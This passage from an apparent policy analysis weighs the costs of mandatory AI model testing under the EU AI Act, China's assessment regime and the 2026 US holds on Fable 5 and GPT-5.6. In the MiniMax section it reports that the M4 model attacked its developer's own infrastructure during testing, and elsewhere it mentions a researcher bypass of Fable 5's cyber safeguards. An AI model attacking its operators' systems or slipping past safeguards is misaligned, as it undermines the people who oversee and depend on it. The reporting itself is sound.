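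CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's minimum standard as going far beyond industry practice. Developers must bring in outside evaluators unless they can justify an exception, and must generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. Small firms may write less detailed reports, and open-weight developers no longer have to protect a model's parameters once they have published them.

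The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand access to a model and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" first. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

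*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. A unit that small could easily create a queue if developers needed its approval to release models. The Act lets them release without approval, so understaffing weakens scrutiny instead.

### What compliance might cost

The best-known estimates date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. The proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, so these figures concern high-risk systems.

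The think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out a supporting study for the Commission. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reports the main estimate as a share of AI investment costs. The researchers listed the tasks each requirement would involve and estimated the cost of the working time. For a system costing €170,000 to develop, they estimated compliance costs of €29,277, including €10,733 for accuracy and robustness and €7,764 for human oversight. The total assumes that the company does none of this work already.

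The Commission's impact assessment gave a lower estimate for the same €170,000 system. It put the supplier's cost at €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, which together make up 5 to 9 percent of the €170,000. It counted human oversight separately, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the system's user.

The Center for Data Innovation, which opposed the proposal, published a much larger estimate. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) predicted that the act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. The accompanying press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (Mueller), put the cost to a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system at up to €400,000.

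Nearly all of that €400,000 appears to be the cost of a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs and checks its products. The supporting study estimated that one would cost up to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought including this cost was misleading because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system. That assumption is reasonable for a medical device manufacturer but much less so for a software startup with eight employees.

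CEPS (2021) replied that the €31 billion estimate was based on its own study, and objected to how the Center had used it. The 17 percent figure applied only to high-risk systems, and only to firms starting from nothing. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. If the share is 10 percent, the average cost across all AI falls from 17 percent to 1.7 percent. Mueller, quoted by ITIF, said the debate depended on this share. That is right, and the headline figure therefore depends on a guess about how regulators would classify thousands of products. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, criticised both the Commission's and the Center's analyses, and considered only costs for individual organisations, which are easier to check.

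Estimates for general-purpose models are scarcer. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compared the cost of compliance with the total investment needed to build such a model, but it used a draft article that the final Act replaced. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* reports a 2026 estimate by the industry group DIGITALEUROPE that complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year. That figure covers the whole Act, including high-risk duties that had not yet taken effect, so it can't be used as the cost of following the Code of Practice.

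Much of the Code's cost is probably fixed, so it would burden small developers most. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year, with half spent on 20 employees at $250,000 each and half on computing and outside testing. That would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company earning $5 billion, but about 70 percent of the $14 million that a startup might pay for a training run that just reaches the threshold. A startup would surely run a smaller programme, but it would still have to do the tests. These figures are invented, and signatories' actual budgets would be far better evidence.

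### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU has since postponed the part of the Act that the 2021 estimates covered. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, in November 2025, and it took effect in late July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

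According to the regulation's preamble, delays with technical standards and national regulators led to a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected". This concession is significant because it comes from the legislators. It concerns uncertainty more than testing, because companies were supposed to comply with requirements whose technical details were unfinished.

The Omnibus also replaces the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a softer duty to support their learning, simplifies registration, and leaves AI in machinery mainly to the existing machinery rules. All small and medium-sized firms can now use a simplified quality management system, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest. The simplified system reduces the cost that made up most of Mueller's €400,000.

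The package also tightens some rules. It bans AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it expands the AI Office's role in enforcement. The package leaves the main duties for general-purpose models in place. A separate Digital Omnibus would amend the EU's privacy, cybersecurity and data-sharing laws, but in July 2026 it still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

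### Products that reached Europe late

Europeans have repeatedly had to wait for AI products that were already on sale elsewhere. The table lists some prominent cases and the reasons companies or regulators gave publicly.

| Product | Release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | May 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy: the Irish regulator wanted more information |
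| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | No law named |
| Meta AI assistant | April 2024 | March 2025 | Privacy: training on users' posts |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU-based developers | "Unpredictable" regulation; privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No law named |
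| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Competition law |

The privacy cases fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the competition cases under the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open parts of their systems to rivals. When Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, it told Axios that the problem was how to train on European users' data under the GDPR, though this is the case people most often attribute to the AI Act.

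The reasons companies give for delaying launches deserve some suspicion. Apple was fighting the Digital Markets Act when it blamed that law for its delay, and Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took the announcement as an admission that the features would shut out rivals. Companies also stagger launches because of language, computing capacity or ordinary caution, which may explain the delays that nobody blamed on a law.

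No company in the table named the AI Act. Six of the seven delays began before August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models took effect, so those duties could have contributed only if companies were preparing for them early. A better test would compare release dates in the EU and elsewhere for models released since then, and check whether the gap is wider for models trained with more than 10^25 operations than for those below that threshold. Europeans lost access to two frontier models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, in June 2026 because of an American export control order rather than the AI Act.

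The table shows that European regulation can delay AI products by months, even if laws other than the AI Act were responsible. The effect on how widely firms use AI is harder to see. In Eurostat's 2024 survey, 13.5 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI, but the share ranged from 3 percent in Romania to nearly 28 percent in Denmark. Firms in both countries were subject to the same EU privacy law and were expecting the same AI Act. The ninefold difference suggests that skills, industry mix and the age of firms' computer systems affect adoption much more than the date when AI products are released.

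### Why Europe has few frontier developers

Stanford University's 2025 AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Critics of the Act often attribute this gap to regulation.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputes that in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She points out that Europe fell behind in technology well before it adopted most of its digital rules. Google and Amazon, for example, were huge companies long before the GDPR began to apply in 2018. She blames Europe's fragmented market, shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws, and weak record of attracting foreign talent.

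Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave more weight to regulation in his 2024 report to the Commission on European competitiveness. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and argued that the burden falls hardest on young companies trying to grow. Meyers (2024), in *Implementing the AI Act*, lists the report among the criticisms that led the Commission to promise to simplify its rules.

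The two disagree less than their supporters suggest. Draghi also emphasised capital, reporting that the EU raised 5 percent of the world's venture funds and the United States 52 percent. In September 2025 he called for a pause only in the AI Act's high-risk rules, and he thought the Code of Practice had helped clarify developers' responsibilities.

Capital looks like the strongest single explanation. In September 2025 Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, raised €1.7 billion, while Anthropic raised $13 billion. Fear of regulation could explain some of that difference, although both companies sell in Europe and have to follow the Act. Britain has no equivalent law, and it also attracts much less investment than the United States. The AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain, or about five times as much per person in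 America. Because Britain kept its version of the GDPR, this comparison is better evidence about the AI Act than about European regulation in general.

Draghi found that electricity is two to three times as expensive for European companies as for American ones, but this is a smaller handicap than that ratio suggests. The $144 million training run in the earlier example used 100,000 chips for 30 days. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the run uses about 100,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost $8 million at an American price of $80 each. Paying two or three times as much would add $8 million to $16 million, which is comparable to the hypothetical compliance budget above and much smaller than the difference in funding.

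The Act also gives developers little reason to leave the EU. A startup that moves from Paris to San Francisco still owes the same duties if it sells in Europe, and it also needs an EU representative. Moving would help only if the startup gave up its European customers, which is easier for an American company than a European one. Mistral's chief executive joined a July 2025 letter from European business leaders asking for a two-year delay to the Act's main duties, but the company agreed to sign the Code that same month.

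Regulation and market fragmentation are also partly the same problem, because a company selling across Europe may have to satisfy a different authority in every country. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which rely heavily on national regulators, could make this worse. Only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a developer answers to one regulator instead of 27.

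## China's compulsory assessment before public launch

China makes developers wait for a regulator before launching a public AI service at home, whereas the European Union requires testing but lets developers release a model without waiting. China's record is therefore the most direct evidence on whether compulsory testing holds back a national AI industry. However, Chinese officials mostly test for different things from those covered by American proposals, and the requirement doesn't apply to some important kinds of release.

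### From application to launch

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven agencies issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. The measures cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its developer must also complete a security assessment. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to include an ordinary chatbot.

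The process has five main steps:

1. The developer screens its training data, builds filters and tests the model against a technical standard. It can do this itself or hire an assessor.
2. It applies to the CAC's provincial office. The application includes the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for labelling data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents and put their own questions to the model. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the national CAC for another review.
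4. The CAC issues a filing number, and the developer can open the service to the public. It must show the model's name and number in the product.
5. The developer separately files a description of its algorithm under rules from 2022.

This official "filing" works much more like a licence than a notification. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, particularly those with many users or illegal content. App stores must check that a service complies before they list it.

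Companies that build an app on somebody else's approved model can register it with the local office, which is easier than the national filing they would otherwise need. By 31 October 2026, developers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 such apps, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

Filings have sped up a great deal. The table combines that notice with earlier counts from Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert.

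| Date | Services filed so far | Average added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | 15 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 45 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 24 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 56 |

The system can handle many applications, but these figures do not include how long each one took. The algorithm filing has a limit of 30 working days, but the Interim Measures set no deadline for the main assessment, and the CAC does not publish waiting times. The best available description is still Sheehan's account that some companies waited several months when the rule was new.

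### What the tests look for

China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, obscenity |
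| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical and mental health |
| Failings in specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable medical answers |

The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. Assessors draw at least 300 of these, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those drawn.

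A third bank contains at least 500 questions the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history. Assessors again draw at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent. Without this test, a developer could pass by making a chatbot that refused to discuss China. Reviewers also check at least 4,000 randomly selected items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.

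These pass rates suit content moderation. A model can answer 15 out of 300 forbidden questions and still pass, which may be tolerable if the result is an embarrassing remark about a politician, but not if it is working instructions for a biological weapon. A test for dangerous capabilities has to establish whether a determined person could get such help at all, which may take experts weeks.

The 2024 document mentioned longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it set no pass mark for them. More recent work has mostly focused on content. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a test that the industry ministry began building in July 2026. It also covers 31 risks in five categories, and assesses qualities such as content safety, fairness, privacy and "value alignment". The institute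 in charge said existing frameworks did not meet complex safety needs.

Chinese developers may test for dangerous capabilities on their own, but they publish little about it. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the firm found published safety results for 31 of them, and that only nine had results available by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

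SemiAnalysis noted that companies could have run tests privately. In many cases they must have, because a public chatbot cannot get a filing number without an assessment, and those results go to the regulator. The count is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't check the safety of Chinese models, but much weaker evidence that nobody tested them. A compulsory test alone also doesn't give cautious buyers the information that might lead them to adopt AI sooner.

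### What the rule leaves out

The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, or to services offered only to foreigners. A developer can therefore use a new model internally and start training the next one while it waits for a filing number, so delays need not accumulate.

Publishing model weights also generally falls outside the measures, because they regulate services and uploading a file of parameters is not providing one. A company could therefore release a model for download worldwide while its own Chinese chatbot was still under review.

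*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the Chinese government chose to allow open-weight releases, since it could have stopped them by legal or other means. Webster thinks officials are confident that they already control the domestic internet. People must verify their identity to reach a large audience online, a top model can require millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, and developers build some political discipline into the weights.

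These exemptions weaken the most popular argument from China's experience, which is that mandatory testing need not hurt competitiveness because Chinese companies largely caught up despite a heavy testing regime. Sheehan is right that they largely caught up, but the regime mostly delayed their services at home, and much of their international success came from weights they could publish without waiting. An American release hold, by contrast, could delay a model everywhere at once.

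### The burden on Chinese companies

Baidu's Ernie Bot is the clearest example of a delayed launch. Baidu unveiled it in March 2023 but restricted it to invited users and business customers for five and a half months, until 31 August, when regulators cleared the first group of chatbots. The rule was probably responsible for only part of the delay, because Baidu may have needed some of that time to improve the product or find enough chips.

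Smaller companies have complained about vague feedback. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou that failed its first assessment without getting a clear explanation. The company had to ask its peers what to change, and the process took months. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that agencies had formed to coach developers for the test, which adds to the cost of compliance.

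The tests themselves need not be expensive. Writing 3,000 questions at five minutes each would take 250 hours. Checking 5,600 items (4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 ordinary answers and 600 answers from the two refusal tests) at two minutes each would take about 190 more. The total is about 440 hours, or eleven weeks of work for one person. The times per item are invented, and the total excludes fixing whatever fails, but a startup that can afford to train a model can probably afford this. Waiting months to earn any revenue would hurt it much more.

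Political disputes can also delay approval. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the CAC had stalled an application from Apple and Alibaba to offer AI features on Chinese iPhones, and linked the delay to the trade dispute with the United States. Loesel warns about similar leverage over companies.

Officials eased the regime early on. An April 2023 draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Under the final text, developers only had to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and officials added the exemption for models that stay out of public use. The registration route later spared many small firms a full assessment, because most startups build on a model that another company has already filed.

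There is no good estimate of the total burden. The CAC publishes the names of services that succeed but not how many applicants failed or gave up, and the registry cannot include firms that never applied, such as those Sheehan describes as having moved into industrial applications. 陈 (2026), in *工信部：人工智能开源大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次*, reports the industry ministry's figure that more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers were using AI by mid-2026. This suggests that the rule has not kept AI out of the economy, although much factory AI is not a public service and would not need a filing.

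### New limits on releasing weights

In July 2026 analysts warned that Beijing might change its approach to open-weight models as they neared the frontier, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026). In October the commerce and science ministries took a first step by proposing to add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) also requires companies, from the day it was issued, to register before they transfer or license any of these technologies abroad.

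The draft export controls cover models that exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute or two trillion parameters, or that rank in the global top ten for capability, according to a social media account linked to state television and cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). They exclude technology that is already public and access through apps and websites.

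Regulators seem to want to record new weights more than to block them. The ministry's spokesperson said open-source releases would get automatic licences, almost as soon as a company applied, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The account that Stan cites said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and won the right to release and license models abroad. If so, the process took six days at most. But the government could now slow licensing if it came to see a model as dangerous.

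Developers have gone further than the regulators. On 3 December DeepSeek published a risk policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company assesses model weights separately from its hosted service and tests them without the service's safeguards, because people who download the weights don't get those safeguards.

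In each risk area, DeepSeek compares a new model with those already available:

| Level | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Extra risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by its ethics committee |
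| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval, and evidence of a wide margin below unacceptable risk |

This relative scale makes commercial sense, because withholding a model does little good if people can already download a stronger one. But it also means that one reckless release by any developer would weaken the standard DeepSeek's next model has to meet. DeepSeek enforces the policy itself, through a committee made up largely of its own managers and staff.

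MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, launched its M4 model the same day without publishing the weights. TrustList's *MiniMax M4* reports that the company wants to finish internal and third-party safety evaluations first, which it hopes will take weeks. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that during testing, M4 broke some published cryptographic schemes and managed to attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax reduced some of M4's abilities in the public version and will offer them separately to approved Chinese research institutions.

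M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, which also puts it above the size limit in the draft export list. Its developer is voluntarily delaying the release of the weights by about 30 days, the length of the review in the American order of June 2026, but customers can use the hosted version in the meantime.

### How far ahead the United States is

The argument that testing would help China depends on the size of the American lead. Researchers measure that lead in months by finding when an American model first scored as well as the best Chinese model on a set of benchmarks. If a Chinese model released in April matches an American one from the previous August, the lead is eight months.

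In January 2026 Epoch AI used its combined index of many benchmarks to estimate that Chinese models had trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek had claimed a gap of only three to six months in its own report on V4, while David Sacks's estimate was six to nine.

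CAISI and DeepSeek disagree mainly because they used different tests. Some of CAISI's tests used unpublished questions, which a developer cannot train for, so its figure is probably the better guide to general ability. CAISI is part of the American government, which may prefer results that show the United States ahead, but DeepSeek has at least as much reason to favor its own model.

Both estimates are more than six months old, and Chinese models have improved since. MiniMax's M4 scored 47 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, up from 19 for its predecessor, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). That put it level with Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A MiniMax executive would not promise that even the next version would beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

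*MiniMax M4 출시* (2026) compares M4 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on two coding tests. M4 scored 33.0 to Fable's 48.8 on one and 44.0 to Fable's 73.3 on the other. These gaps are large, but converting them into a lead in months requires knowing when an American model first scored 33 or 44. The lead may also differ by subject. Webster cites a joint American and British assessment from July 2026 that rated top Chinese models as lagging significantly in offensive cyber abilities.

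These measurements all compare released models. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, so the lead inside the laboratories may be longer than the lead among released models. A hold on public release alone would leave the internal lead mostly unchanged.

### What a 30-day hold would change

The table compares a one-time delay of 30 days with each estimate.

| Estimate | US lead | Share lost to a 30-day delay |
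|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek on V4 | 3 to 6 months | 16 to 33 percent |
| Sacks | 6 to 9 months | 11 to 16 percent |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months | 14 percent |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 12 percent |

The middle estimates imply that a hold would shorten the public lead by about an eighth. That loss matters, but it is smaller than the disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek, and much smaller than the ten-month range in Epoch AI's figures. If the hold also stopped work on the next model, a seven-month lead could disappear after about seven model generations.

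A single delay could shorten the American lead by less than 30 days, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If their models depend significantly on such distillation, delaying an American release would also delay their access to training material. Nobody has measured how much of the lead this would preserve.

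American companies have recently accepted delays of their own. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, and that OpenAI also paused some internal training for safety reasons. If Anthropic's release slips by the same amount, the delay will be roughly twice as long as a 30-day hold.

Chips probably affect the lead far more than testing does. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips and had never been money. MiniMax also describes limited computing power and memory as the main constraints on building M4. It used Huawei's 950DT chip, which it says has 13 percent of the computing power and half the high-speed memory of Nvidia's GB300.

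If an American developer needs 30 days for a training run, a Chinese developer with the same number of chips at 13 percent of the speed would need about 230 days. The Chinese developer could shorten the run with more chips, if it could obtain and power them, or with more efficient methods. MiniMax, for example, redesigned M4 to need much less of the scarce memory. Still, the 200-day delay in this example is nearly seven times as long as the hold. Looser American controls on chip exports could easily shrink the American lead more than a testing law would.

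The United States has also attracted more private AI investment. Stanford's AI Index put China's total at $9 billion in 2024, about a twelfth of the American figure. The Chinese total leaves out most state support and what large companies such as Alibaba spend internally. The gap may be closing. According to Stan, DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026, more than China's private total for 2024.

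### Adoption abroad

Another reply to the calculation above is that the lead in months is the wrong measure. If companies around the world build their products on Chinese models, China could gain influence and revenue even if its models are half a year behind. Webster suggests that people who use Alibaba's Qwen models might buy its cloud services and come to view China more favorably. Cheap open-weight models also put pressure on the high prices that American companies charge.

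Chinese open-weight models have spread widely. 陈 gives the industry ministry's figure of more than 10 billion downloads worldwide by July 2026. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, because automated systems may fetch the same model thousands of times, and they bring the developer no direct revenue. National shares of downloads are more informative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese models made up 17 percent of recent downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 16 percent for American models.

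That happened before the American government had held back any model, so release holds can't explain it. Webster points to price and American companies' decision to keep even their older models closed. He also suggests that China's chip shortage encourages open releases, since a company without enough chips to serve its users can let them run the model on their own hardware. Export controls may therefore have protected the American lead while making Chinese models more popular abroad.

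A short hold on a new model gives most customers little reason to switch to a Chinese one. Suppose the American lead is seven months and a developer finishes a new model every two months. During a 30-day hold, its customers still have the previous model, which is at most about three months behind the new one and roughly four months ahead of China's best. Some may prefer a Chinese model because it is cheaper, but that was true before the hold. The risk is much greater if the government cuts off a model that businesses already depend on. Some customers did turn to Chinese models after the American restrictions of summer 2026.

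The adoption argument is strongest for American open-weight models. Nobody can recall weights after publication, so evaluators would have good reason to examine them longer. A developer facing an uncertain review might keep its model closed, and foreign companies that want to run a model on their own machines would then have fewer American options. A law could reduce this risk by exempting models clearly weaker than those already available for download, much as DeepSeek's policy does with its lowest level.

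## The US holds on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted two finished frontier models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, within two weeks. No American law required developers to submit models for testing, so officials improvised. Their actions are still the closest the United States has come to a compulsory release hold. Anthropic was preparing to go public, so it published unusually detailed figures for the months before and after the restrictions.

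### From June 9 to July 9

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed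 available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, reported that the White House was also concerned about China's access. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said that other public models could do the same things without a bypass. David Sacks sided with the government and said Anthropic had "refused to fix" the problem, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026).

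On June 26, after two weeks of talks, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 and reached customers of the big cloud platforms soon afterwards.

Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the US government had never before asked a company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The limited preview began on June 26.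 *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the White House cleared a full launch after technical testing. OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9.

| Model and users | Period without access | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, all customers | June 12 to July 1 | 19 |
| Mythos 5, approved US organisations | June 12 to June 26 | 14 |
| Mythos 5, other partners, including foreign ones | June 12 until after June 30 | More than 18 |
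| GPT-5.6, approved partners | None | 0 |
| GPT-5.6, everyone else | June 26 to July 9 | 13 |

The 13-day figure assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. The company might have chosen a gradual launch anyway, or launched earlier if it had not been briefing officials since before the Fable shutdown. A 19-day delay is about 9 percent of an American lead of about seven months, and a 13-day delay is about 6 percent.

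### What the shutdown cost Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter of the shutdown. The figures in the table come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | |
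| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144 percent |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47 percent |

Fable 5 was back on sale from the first day of the slower third quarter, so the shutdown could have reduced that quarter's sales only through after-effects, such as lost trust or stricter safeguards.

The slowdown has several other possible explanations. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue, according to Nolan. Without them, growth would have been about 52 percent, so they account for only a small part of the slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) points to strong competition from OpenAI, several Claude models that people disliked, a possible summer lull, and Fable's data rules. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and it has said that this carries real costs with customers, but it adopted the policy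 before the directive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) adds that the company is getting stricter with customers who break its rules, which could also affect growth.

The timing also suggests that the shutdown was not the main cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* put the company's annualised revenue at more than $47 billion when the model came out. By July it was above $65 billion, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year, not much higher than the July figure. If these numbers are comparable, sales grew quickly during the shutdown and the weeks after it, then slowed later in the summer. This is only suggestive, because Weiss Ratings is an investor site and companies calculate annualised revenue in different ways.

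Anthropic probably lost only modest sales during the 19-day shutdown itself. It was earning $47 billion a year, or about $2.4 billion over 19 days, and most of that came from models the directive did not affect. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus, the next model down. Suppose that customers who provided a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would have moved from Opus to Fable 5 and used it just as much. Their spending would have doubled, so the shutdown would have cost Anthropic about $245 million, or 2 percent of that quarter's revenue. The one-tenth share is invented, and the true loss would be smaller if customers postponed work until July and larger if some left for a competitor.

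Anthropic discussed the episode in the prospectus for its share sale. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report, says the company told investors that the government could take similar action again, and that this could cause "significant reputational harm". The report gives no estimate of lost sales. A prospectus must list possible risks, so the warning shows that the risk is real but not that customers left.

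Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which makes any loss of customers harder to attribute. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Claude (Fortune, 2026), which it would have done without the June directive.

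The new filter probably made Fable 5 a slightly worse product. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, and blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that users complained the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. Users had also complained about Fable's safeguards before the directive, so only the increase in blocked requests can be attributed to the hold. Anthropic has not said how large that increase was.

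To get its models back, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. These are continuing expenses, although the company had already been working with government testers for nearly two years.

The directive could also have slowed research, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models, which most pre-release holds would not do. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restrictions imposed just before release do not slow the frontier of development. This argument fits GPT-5.6 better than Fable 5. Still, Anthropic launched another model, Claude Sonnet 5, around the time the controls ended, so its work did not stop.

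### Who had to wait for GPT-5.6

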